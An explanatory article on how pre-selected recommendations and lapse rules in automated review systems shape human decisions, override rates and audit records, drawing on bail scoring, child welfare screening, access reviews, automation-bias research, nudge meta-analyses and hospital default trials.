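# How default options in automated recommendations shape human decisions and audit records

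## What a default is on a review screen, and how it can decide a case

A default option is the outcome that takes effect unless someone changes it. Most people know defaults from software settings and enrolment forms. They also appear wherever an organisation has staff review outcomes proposed by a computer model. Child welfare offices do this when sorting reports of suspected neglect, as do some lenders when screening loan applications. Officially, a person decides every one of these cases. But the form may already contain the proposed outcome when the reviewer opens it, or the outcome may take effect on a set date even if nobody opens the form. In either situation, it is fair to ask how much of the decision the reviewer made.

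The answer turns on small details of the screen and of the rules behind it, and everyday language tends to blur them.

### Predictions, recommendations and pre-selected outcomes

A prediction is a model's estimate about a case, such as a risk score. A recommendation names an action, and somebody has to supply the rule that leads from the estimate to that action. Organisations often introduce both at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but Kentucky introduced them decades apart. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the state has scored criminal defendants before trial since 1976. The version that took effect in March 2011 had twelve questions, with points for the answers (seven for a new charge while another case was pending, two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse) and a maximum of 24. Judges learned whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk, and then decided whether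 to set money bail, the sum a defendant must put up to await trial at home. In June 2011 the legislature passed a law that recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring didn't change, but judges now received a recommended action for defendants with up to 13 points, the top of the moderate band, and none for those with 14 or more.

Alex Albright, the economist whose study McKay reports, places such systems on a spectrum. At one end, people decide without algorithmic information, and at the other, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome. In between, people receive predictions alone or predictions with recommendations. The spectrum is useful but leaves out how the recommendation appears on the screen. It can be a sentence beside an empty form, or the form can open with the recommended outcome already ticked, or pre-selected. A form that opens with nothing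 ticked and requires the reviewer to pick an outcome before continuing is called an active choice.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in 2016, shows child welfare staff only a prediction for some reports and a pre-selected decision for others. The model estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report of suspected abuse or neglect. Call screeners use it when deciding whether to "screen in" a report, meaning investigate it, or screen it out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that the tool scores reports from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number, and the application sets the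 decision to screen in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is aged seven or older, the screener sees a low-risk notice, and the application sets the decision to screen out. For some reports, such as one with a score of 15 or one with a score of 5 in a home with a toddler, the screener sees only the score.

Supervisors can override the preset decision by choosing an outcome other than the one recommended, and the department reports that they regularly do. The department's earlier *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the automatic screen-in flag of that time as a default action that staff did not have to follow. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff agreed with 61 percent of the flags.

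### One review, from opening to deadline

Organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID software to control who can log in to what. In its periodic "access reviews", a manager or another reviewer gets a list of people and decides who keeps access. Microsoft documents the review screen in enough detail to follow a case from start to finish. The recommendations come from simple rules, but the reviewer is in much the same position as one using a trained model's recommendations.

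According to Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews*, the system recommends denying access to anyone who has been inactive for 30 days or more or, by another method, to anyone whose access differs from that of their peers. The reviewer can select names and press Approve, Deny or Don't know. Another button, Accept recommendations, applies the system's recommendations to the selected names or, if none are selected, to everyone the reviewer has not yet dealt with. The reviewer then clicks Submit to finish, and can complete a list of any length this way without reading a single row.

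Disagreeing takes longer because the reviewer has to select the names and press a different button. Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps* describes a setting that lets administrators require reviewers to give a reason when they approve access. Because the requirement applies only to approvals, whether it adds work to disagreeing depends on what the system recommended. If the system recommends removing someone, a reviewer who wants to keep that person has to write a reason, while one who accepts the removal does not.

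Elsewhere, rejecting a recommendation may take more work than accepting it. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, complained to the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, about IPIC, a Home Office tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should act on and how. The group says caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), issued nine months earlier in a freedom-of-information dispute, the Home Office says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in another system. The regulator accepted this description. The two accounts could both be true, because staff may be free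 to reject a recommendation even if doing so takes more work.

Overriding a default may also require a second person's approval. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services names intake supervisors as the people who can override a preset decision, so a call screener who disagrees presumably has to involve one. According to the department's summary of interviews by outside researchers, some screeners said they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with the tool. Effort is only one of several reasons people keep a default.

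A default can also decide a case when the review deadline passes. In Microsoft's product, the administrator chooses in advance, from a list headed "If reviewers don't respond", what happens to users who have not been reviewed by then. The system can leave their access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow its own recommendation. This setting is a lapse rule, which fixes the outcome when the reviewer does nothing in time. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* explains that under "Take recommendations", the system automatically applies its recommendations to every user still awaiting a response. The review then carries the status "Auto-Reviewed", which shows that the system recorded those decisions.

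A default can be the option already selected when a review form opens, or the outcome that applies if no one acts before the deadline, and the two can differ. For example, a form might open with "deny" selected, so that a hurried reviewer who submits it as is denies the case, while the case stays as it was if the reviewer is absent and the deadline passes.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had terms for part of this long before such software existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale of ten levels of automation countered the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not, according to a book chapter on the O'Reilly site. The table below paraphrases the scale as it appears in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in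 Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell), a study of people supervising several drones at once.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person takes every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the available actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests a single action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggested action if the person approves |
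| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out the action |
| 7 | Acts without asking, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, without regard to the person |

The levels that matter for a review screen are 4, 5 and 6. For example, a computer in a benefits office might recommend refusing a claim. At level 4, the computer only displays the recommendation, and the reviewer has to make the decision and carry it out. At level 5, the computer sends the refusal once the reviewer approves it, so the claim waits if the reviewer is off sick. At level 6, the computer sends the refusal on Friday unless the reviewer objects first, so the refusal goes out even if the reviewer is off sick. Cummings and Mitchell call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management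 by exception. The matching terms for office decisions are approval by consent, where the system acts only after a person approves, and approval by exception, where it acts unless a person objects in time.

The time to object can be very short. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each operator supervised four drones. In the version with approval by exception, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before the computer armed or fired a weapon, to give the operator a chance to stop the action. Cummings and Mitchell doubted that this design suits actions where a mistake has very serious consequences.

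An organisation can move from level 5 to level 6 without changing the reviewer's buttons. If an access review leaves unanswered cases unchanged, a recommended removal needs a person's approval, which is roughly level 5. If the administrator switches the lapse rule to "Take recommendations", the same review runs at level 6 for every case the reviewer does not answer. Identifying the level therefore requires checking the settings as well as the screen.

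The scale also leaves out how much work each act takes, because its levels describe only who must act before something happens. A recommendation in a line of text and a recommendation already ticked can both count as level 5, although a reviewer has to choose an outcome on an empty form and only has to confirm one that is already ticked. Sheridan and Verplank can hardly be faulted for this, since, as the O'Reilly chapter points out, they never intended the scale as guidance for designers.

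### Automation bias and its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and, as Cummings and Mitchell describe it, to fail to seek evidence that might contradict its recommendation. It can lead to commission errors, in which a reviewer does something wrong because the aid advised it. For example, a reviewer might refuse a valid claim because the screen recommended refusal, without opening the file containing a payslip that would have proved the claim valid. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a reviewer misses a problem, such as a forged document, because the aid did not flag it.

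In the drone simulation, Cummings and Mitchell counted a weapon released on the wrong target as an error of commission. Messages in a chat window occasionally announced that a target was no longer on the list. Under approval by exception, the computer fired unless the operator vetoed it. An operator who missed the message and let the veto period run out therefore committed this error by doing nothing, even though the correction was on the same pair of screens.

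Agreement with a recommendation is not by itself a sign of bias, because the reviewer may have checked the evidence and found the recommendation sound. But the outcome is the same whether the reviewer clicks after ten minutes with the file or after one second.

### A day with 1,000 cases

A hypothetical office handles 1,000 cases a day. Each case opens with the model's recommendation already selected, and the reviewer can see the evidence with one click. If no reviewer has acted on a case by the deadline, the recommended outcome takes effect.

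| What the reviewer did | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the evidence and kept the recommendation | 90 | As recommended |
| Opened the evidence and changed the outcome | 30 | Different |
| Accepted with one click, evidence unopened | 700 | As recommended |
| Nothing before the deadline | 180 | As recommended |

So 970 of the 1,000 outcomes match the model's recommendation. The effective decision in each case is the step that in practice determined the outcome, whoever the record names as the decider. The reviewer plainly made that decision in the 30 overrides. It is reasonable to credit the reviewer in the 90 cases where they looked and agreed, though with some doubt, since reading a file with the answer already ticked is not quite the same as reading it with no answer ticked. In the 180 untouched cases, no reviewer decided anything, and the lapse rule put the recommendation into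 effect.

The 700 cases are hard to classify because a person acted in each of them, and could have acted otherwise, but did so without looking at the evidence. If an approving click counts as a decision, people made 820 decisions that day, but if a decision requires at least a look at the evidence, they made 120. On the stricter view, the outcome of the 700 was fixed when the model's output met the rule that turned it into a recommendation, and the click allowed that outcome to take effect.

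The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overrides, also depends on what counts as "reviewed". It is 25 percent if someone must have opened the evidence, about 3.7 percent if a click is enough, and 3 percent if lapsed cases count too. A manager who sees only the lowest figure might conclude that the model is nearly always right. If reviewers had opened the other 880 cases and changed them at the 25 percent rate, they would have altered another 220 outcomes. That estimate is probably too high, because reviewers tend to open cases that already look odd, but the office can't check it from its stored records.

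Suppose the record holds only a name and an outcome for each case. The attribution, meaning the record of who or what made the decision, is then a named member of staff in all 1,000 rows, including the 180 cases that no member of staff touched. Two more fields, one for whether the reviewer opened the evidence and one for whether the deadline passed first, would distinguish those cases from the rest.

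## Why reviewers leave a recommendation in place

In the hypothetical office with 1,000 cases a day, reviewers accepted 700 recommendations with one click, without opening the evidence. Perhaps they were saving time or trusted the model. They may also have worried about having to explain if they changed an outcome and it went badly. The office's records would look the same whatever the reason, but the remedies differ. A shorter override form would help reviewers who are short of time but do little for those who fear blame.

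### Effort, advice and the starting point

Psychologists have several explanations for why people keep a preselected option, and more than one can apply to the same person.

The simplest explanation is that changing a recommendation takes effort and leaving it in place takes none. If effort were the only reason, the default would stop influencing reviewers once both choices took the same number of clicks, and reviewers would make the effort when a lot depended on the case. It also wouldn't matter who had set the default, or why.

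People may also read the default as advice. A new caseworker who finds "refuse" already ticked may reasonably assume that the department has seen many similar claims and knows how they usually turn out. If so, the default should influence novices more than experienced staff, and should stop influencing reviewers who learn that the ticks are random. Moving the recommendation from a ticked box to a line of text shouldn't change much, because the advice is the same.

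Reviewers may also treat the ticked outcome as the starting point from which they measure gains and losses. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979, holds that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A reviewer who wrongly changes "refuse" to "pay" may then feel worse than one who wrongly leaves "pay" in place, although both have made the same mistake. If so, the default should still have some influence even when accepting and changing it take the same number of clicks and the reviewer knows that the tick carries no information.

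These explanations are hard to separate when the recommendations come from a trained model. Such recommendations usually carry information, so some of the agreement comes from people learning from them.

### Attention

Reviewers may also stop looking closely without deciding to. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises the best-known account of this, published by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in 2010. In that account, complacency (watching an automated system less closely than one should) and automation bias are both responses, conscious or not, to trusting the system too much. The bias tends to grow when the aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and when users get no case-by-case feedback about confidence. Workload, time pressure and the division of responsibility also affect it.

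Both of those features appear in systems described earlier. Kentucky's 2011 law gave judges a recommended action, where before they had only a risk level. In Allegheny County, the high-risk notice replaces the score, so a call screener can't tell a family that scored 18 from one that scored 20. The attention account predicts that reviewers in both places will agree without examining the recommendation more often than they would if they saw only the scores.

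Researchers used to attribute automation bias mainly to divided attention, as in pilots doing several things at once. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found it in people with a single task, such as interpreting heart traces. Relieving reviewers of other work may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Researchers also disagree about how much trust contributes to this behavior. In an older account by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, people use the aid as a shortcut instead of looking for information, whatever they think of computers. Skitka's group found in 2000 that believing computers to be better decision-makers was only weakly related to commission errors. The same belief had strongly predicted compliance in an earlier study by the group, where all the relevant information was easy to see. The researchers explained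 the difference by proposing that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to get. On a review screen, trust might therefore matter most when the evidence is beside the recommendation, while effort might matter most when reviewers need several clicks to reach it.

### When checking stops being worth the trouble

A reviewer can also stop checking for quite sensible reasons. Suppose a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, a check catches a wrong one with probability *q*, and each error that gets through does harm worth *H*. A check then saves *e* × *q* × *H* on average. If it costs *c*, it pays only when

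*e* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

In a made-up benefits office, a wrong outcome costs $400, a check takes $4 of staff time, and checks catch half the errors. Checking saves money when more than 2 percent of recommendations are wrong. At an error rate of 3 percent, the average check prevents $6 in losses, more than the $4 it costs, so the reviewers check everything. Out of 1,000 claims, 30 recommendations are wrong. The reviewers catch 15, and the other 15 errors reach claimants.

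Then the supplier improves the model and the error rate falls to 1.9 percent. An average check now saves $3.80, which is less than it costs. If the reviewers stop checking, all 19 errors reach claimants, four more than before the model improved. The office can still call this an improvement, since the total cost of checks and errors has fallen from $10,000 to $7,600.

Reviewers probably have even less personal incentive to check, because they spend the time while the claimant usually bears the $400. They also can't easily know the error rate without checking. A reviewer who has stopped checking finds no errors, and so may not notice that the model has become worse.

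Some recommendations are still worth checking, because errors tend to cluster in ways an average doesn't show. For example, if 10 percent of recommendations for self-employed claimants are wrong, checking one of those claims saves $20 and is well worth doing, even when the average claim isn't worth checking.

### When disagreeing has its own cost

In the explanations so far, the reviewer gains nothing from agreement itself. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, build on their 2022 model, in which the recommendation becomes a reference point and the reviewer can be worse off simply for departing from it.

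In that model, a recommendation gives the decision-maker useful information about the case, but it also distorts the choice by adding a personal reason to avoid one of the options. That reason may come from loss aversion, as above, or from the workplace. A manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the software recommended the person, and a doctor who departed from a recommended treatment can expect harder questions if the patient comes to harm. In a study of Kentucky judges, Alex Albright tries to determine whether recommendations work by changing beliefs or by changing these personal incentives.

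A simplified bail case shows the size of the distortion. A judge must release or detain a defendant. Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that release ends badly, after taking everything into account, including what the recommendation reveals. Needlessly detaining someone costs *K*, and a release that ends badly costs *L*. Detention then has an expected cost of *K*(1 − *p*), because it is needless whenever release would have gone well. Release has an expected cost of *Lp*. The judge should release when *Lp* is less than *K*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

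*p* < *K*/(*K* + *L*).

The model can also include a loss *d* for going against the recommendation. If the recommendation is to detain, releasing has an expected loss of *Lp* + *d*, and the threshold falls to (*K* − *d*)/(*K* + *L*). If the recommendation is to release, the extra *d* applies to detaining, and the threshold rises to (*K* + *d*)/(*K* + *L*).

With *K* = 1, *L* = 3 and *d* = 0.4, the threshold is 0.25 without a recommendation, 0.15 when the recommendation is to detain and 0.35 when it is to release.

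| Judge's estimate *p* | No recommendation | "Detain" | "Release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.20 | Release | Detain | Release |
| 0.30 | Detain | Detain | Release |
| 0.40 | Detain | Detain | Detain |

When the judge's estimate for a defendant is between 0.15 and 0.35, the recommendation alone determines the decision. The estimate in each row is the same whatever the recommendation, so the judge isn't learning from the algorithm. At 0.20, release has an expected loss of 0.6 and detention 0.8, so the judge should release the defendant. But if the algorithm recommends detention, the judge's expected loss from release rises to 1.0, so the judge keeps the defendant in jail.

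The flat cost *d* is a variant of the model. In the main version, the judge bears an extra cost only if departing from the recommendation turns out to be a mistake. Loss aversion is one way to derive this cost. If the judge feels losses twice as strongly as gains, a bad release against a "detain" recommendation costs 6 instead of 3, and a needless detention against a "release" recommendation costs 2 instead of 1. The thresholds become about 0.14 and 0.40. The two versions differ most when the judge is certain. In the main version, a judge who knows that a defendant is harmless faces no extra cost for releasing them, because the release can't turn out to be a mistake. With a flat cost higher than *K*, the same judge would follow a "detain" recommendation despite knowing the defendant was harmless. That seems far-fetched for a judge, but less so for a clerk who needs a supervisor's signature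 for every override.

Overriding a recommendation can also be riskier for the reviewer in one direction than in the other. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation and that person commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have done no harm. Judges may therefore face consequences for ignoring "detain" and hardly any for ignoring "release", in which case the recommendations as a group push towards detention.

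A recommendation can therefore be worse than none. If the algorithm uses the same file as the judge and adds no information, its recommendation can't improve the judge's estimate, but the downside of disagreeing still moves the threshold. When the algorithm does add useful information, the benefit has to outweigh this distortion for the recommendation to improve decisions.

### Why withholding some recommendations can help

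In the model, one remedy is for the system to recommend an action only when it is confident that following the recommendation would improve on what the person would do unaided. In the remaining cases, the judge gets no recommendation, faces no penalty for disagreeing and goes back to the 0.25 threshold, but loses whatever the algorithm could have contributed. Hiding a full risk score could only worsen the decisions of a judge who felt no pressure to agree. If the judge does feel that pressure, the trade can be a good one near the threshold, where the score gives little indication of which action is better.

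This depends on judges inferring nothing about a defendant from the lack of a recommendation. If a judge knew that the system withheld recommendations only for fairly dangerous defendants, the judge would treat a missing recommendation as a warning.

Allegheny County's tool presets a decision for only some reports. But screeners see the score for the rest, and a 17 out of 20 may feel like a recommendation even when no decision is preset.

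The 2024 paper adds an experiment to the theory. McLaughlin and Spiess had 1,083 people each make 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted but not which of five personality types the applicant had. The algorithm used the personality type but not the job. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent in sales and 40 percent in communications. Either piece of information, used perfectly on its own, gave the right answer 76 percent of the time.

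| Recommendations shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| What the algorithm would do if it decided alone | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on two personality types | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Designed for those applicants, and silent on the same two types | 80.1% |

Withholding recommendations was associated with better decisions in one comparison (76.2 against 78.8 percent) but not in the other (81.6 against 80.1), where the difference was within the margin of error. The larger gain came from designing the recommendations around what participants didn't know. The most successful algorithm recommended rejecting all applicants with two of the five personality types, even though engineers with those types were good candidates. It worked because participants often ignored the recommendation when they could see that the applicant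 was an engineer.

Overriding a recommendation in the experiment took no extra work, and participants could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct, whether or not it matched the recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether disagreeing feels burdensome. Participants went against about a quarter of the recommendations from the most successful algorithm. That algorithm relies on people overriding it, so it might do badly in an office that requires a written reason for every override.

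### The moral buffer

The bail example assumes that the judge feels the full weight of both kinds of mistake. Mary Cummings, an engineer who also co-wrote the drone study, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a computer interface can weaken that feeling. It can create what she calls a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from what they do. This distance can arise because the person affected is far away and because the machine seems to be in charge.

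Cummings argues by analogy. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70 percent refused when they could see the other person, but only 35 percent refused when that person was remote and out of contact. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found that soldiers resist killing at close quarters but hardly ever refuse to fire from a distance. Neither example involved a review screen, and refusing a benefit claim is different from firing a missile. Still, a claimant who appears only as a row in a list is remote in much the same sense.

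In the bail example, if the interface halves how strongly the judge feels both kinds of mistake, *K* falls to 0.5 and *L* to 1.5. The threshold without a recommendation stays at 0.25, so the judge would decide as before when working alone. But with *d* still at 0.4, the thresholds under a recommendation move to 0.05 and 0.45, which doubles the range of cases that the recommendation settles. A moral buffer could therefore make people more likely to follow a recommendation without making them harsher or more lenient when they decide alone. It would also make them less inclined to check, since they would feel less strongly about the harm they might prevent.

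Cummings suspects that people pass responsibility to the computer as they do to colleagues in a group, where each person tends to make less effort than they would alone. She suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. A second signature may therefore not be a good safeguard, since each signatory may count on the other to have looked. But she also cites an experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer automation errors, so a second person who asked for reasons might help.

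### Is it a mistake to defer?

Leaving a recommendation in place can also be the right decision. If a tool is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer 80 percent, a reviewer who can't tell which cases the tool gets wrong does best by always agreeing. A fair amount of evidence supports deference. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review of 53 articles in which the person assisted by an algorithm outperformed both the unaided person and the algorithm in only 16. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Some people also defer too little, rejecting an algorithm that is better than they are after seeing it make a mistake.

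But whether a reviewer should override the tool depends on which of them is more likely to be right about that case, not on which is more accurate overall. Suppose the tool gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and the reviewer overrides it in five where the file contains something the tool never saw. If four of those overrides are correct, the total rises to 93. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases they override, even if they would do much worse than the tool on the other 95. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether reviewers have information the tool lacks and can recognise when it matters. The hiring experiment deliberately gave reviewers such information, but reviewers in an office who see only the data the model used don't have it.

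Jovchevski and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology, object to deference on other grounds. They distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow the aid without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, where people know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. They think the weak form is plausibly a kind of negligence. In the strong form, people treat the system as a higher authority than the evidence in front of them, which the researchers argue interferes with people's autonomy and their duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

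The distinction is useful, but real cases don't always fit it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. The crews followed the system's classification even though they had noticed it was unreliable. But Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude from automation bias any errors forced on people by an unreasonable workload or by having no time to check. According to Cummings, the Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto, so it is debatable whether their case counts as automation bias under that definition.

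Their argument doesn't fully answer the case for deference either. They define strong automation bias as resting on unwarranted trust, but people who defend deference have in mind a tool that has earned that trust. A claimant who wants the correct outcome won't be much persuaded by an appeal to the reviewer's autonomy either. The duty to judge is the stronger point, at least where an organisation has promised that a person will consider each case. A reviewer who always defers breaks that promise, even if the tool is right more often than the reviewer would be.

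## Trials that changed only the pre-selected option

A reviewer may keep the option a trained model pre-selected because it was pre-selected or because of the information behind the selection. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the default while keeping the available choices the same. Most of these studies involve no AI and concern decisions about matters such as pensions, blood tests and painkillers. The default is usually the same for everyone, so it contains no information about the individual case, though people may still read it as general advice.

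### How large the effect is on average

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in choice, where people got something only if they asked for it, with an opt-out choice, where they got it unless they declined. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual results. Where the outcome was yes or no, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

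That figure compares two opposite defaults, since the default on an opt-in form is already "no". An office makes a smaller change when it pre-selects an option on a form that had no default. Suppose 37 percent of people choose an option under opt-in, 64 percent under opt-out, and 50 percent when they must choose without a default. The gap between the two defaults is 27 points, but pre-selecting the option adds only 14 points to the 50 percent who would choose it anyway. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice, so their average doesn't measure the effect of this smaller change.

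The results also varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people could take them as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, or as the status quo. This fits two of the explanations for why reviewers keep a recommendation: they read it as advice, and they treat it as a starting point. But the pattern comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

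The effect of a default also seems to depend on how long people have to decide. In four experiments, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and that the effect was trivial or absent when they had longer. If the same holds at work, a caseworker with a long queue will keep more defaults than one with more time for each file.

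### The dispute over publication bias

Studies with striking results are easier to publish, so an average of published results can be too high. This became a public dispute after Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges in *The effectiveness of nudging*. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. They estimated an average effect of 0.62 for defaults and 0.45 for all nudges, the latter subsequently corrected to 0.43. They found signs of publication bias and accepted that the true effect was probably smaller.

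Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the corrected data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines many statistical models of how unfavourable results might have gone missing and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. They also repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study.

| Nudges | Average before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
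|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The table groups defaults with other techniques, such as changing the range of options or the effort each one takes, so it gives no corrected figure for defaults alone. The corrected estimate for the whole group is 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When only the most precise results were included, the odds were about three to one in favour of an effect.

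In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 for all nudges. They named defaults as one of the few exceptions, citing the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Tests in that meta-analysis suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. The meta-analysis is still weaker support than it looks because, as Jachimowicz and colleagues warned, such tests for bias are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

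*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a Replication Index blog post from September 2026 that was not peer reviewed, challenged the near-zero averages. About 91 percent of the published estimates are positive, and many are only just above zero. The methods used to correct for publication bias assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve centres near zero, about as many nudges should backfire as work, so the methods treat the missing negative results as unpublished. But the published results would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired, so those results alone can't settle which explanation is true.

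Using only positive results, the post reports an average effect of 0.37 after correction. An average of positive results is bound to be positive, so this figure can't show an organisation how likely a new default is to work. But the post is right that an average near zero doesn't mean every effect is zero, and Maier and colleagues also say that some nudges might be effective. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different studies at all. The same objection applies to a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies, which Stehlík (2025) summarises in *Signal vs. Noise*. That synthesis also found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correcting for publication bias.

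The size of the average default effect therefore remains unsettled. For a review screen, that average matters less than how professionals respond to a pre-ticked box at work, which hospitals have tested directly.

### Hospital order forms

Clinicians admitting a patient to hospital order tests and drugs through electronic forms, often with some items already ticked. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer certain patients a test for hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of prompting clinicians at two university hospitals to order this test. Under the old system, an interrupting alert required clinicians to order the test or give a reason for not ordering it. Under the new one, the standard admission form had the test already ticked, and clinicians had to give a reason for removing it.

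The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all sites eventually get the new system in a random order. The table shows the share of eligible patients for whom a clinician ordered the test.

| Period | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2020 | 41.5% (alert) | 34.5% (alert) |
| September 2020 to January 2021 | 47.5% (alert) | 76.9% (pre-ticked) |
| January to April 2021 | 84.5% (pre-ticked) | 78.5% (pre-ticked) |

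Across the whole trial, clinicians ordered the test for 42.4 percent of patients under the alert and 80.5 percent under the pre-ticked order. The share of patients who had the test rose by less, from 38.1 to 69.9 percent. Some patients may have gone home before anyone could take the sample, and others may have declined the blood test, whereas a benefits claimant has no chance to stop a refusal before it goes out.

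The trial is good evidence for the new system as a package, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from pre-selection. The hospitals also removed the alert and moved the order to a form that clinicians were already filling in, which saved them clicks.

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 study by Olson that came closer to changing only the pre-selected option. A hospital changed a platelet count, a blood test, from "optional" to "preselected" on the form that clinicians used after blood transfusions. Clinicians ordered the count for 7 percent of patients before the change and 59.4 percent afterwards. The share dropped to 7.5 percent after the hospital switched the default back.

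A new guideline or growing interest in platelet counts might explain the rise, but either would be unlikely to disappear just as the hospital removed the tick. The drop also suggests that clinicians hadn't come to think of the test as necessary, because many would then have kept ordering it themselves. Even so, about four patients in ten had no order while the box was ticked, so the default was far from determining the outcome in every case.

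Raban and colleagues found nine changes of default in hospital systems, and all nine moved care in the direction the hospital wanted. This result deserves some caution because none of the studies had a low risk of bias, and hospitals have little reason to publish a paper when a new default makes no difference.

### Opioid quantities

The default on a prescription form for opioid painkillers is a number that the prescriber can change to any other, which allows a slightly different test. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) studied a new default of 12 pills, a three-day supply that matched national guidance for patients new to these drugs. Prescribers could type over the number without giving a reason, though a larger prescription took 24 keystrokes, compared with nine for the default.

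The study was not randomised. At a university practice in New York, the share of prescriptions within the guideline rose from 12 to 31 percent. The share was already rising before the new default, and the estimated immediate increase was 11 percentage points after adjusting for that trend. At a network of community health centres, about 44 percent of prescriptions were already within the guideline, and the new default made no statistically significant difference.

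Ancker and colleagues suggest that the health centres had less room to improve because their practice already matched the guideline more closely. This is plausible, although more than half of their prescriptions were still above the recommended amount. The estimate for the health centres, a rise of 7 points, was also imprecise. Its confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 17, so the true effect could have been as large as the university's.

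The two sites also started from different forms. The quantity field had been blank at the health centres, while at the university it had been blank for some drugs and set to a 7-day or 30-day supply for others. The new default therefore often replaced a larger one at the university. That alone could have produced a bigger change there, just as switching from opt-in to opt-out makes more difference than pre-selecting an option where there was no default.

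A default can also change the most common choice without changing the average, so looking only at the mean can hide its effect. Raban and colleagues include a 2018 study by Delgado in which a hospital went from no default to a default of 10 or 20 tablets. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 percent, but the mean number of tablets hardly changed.

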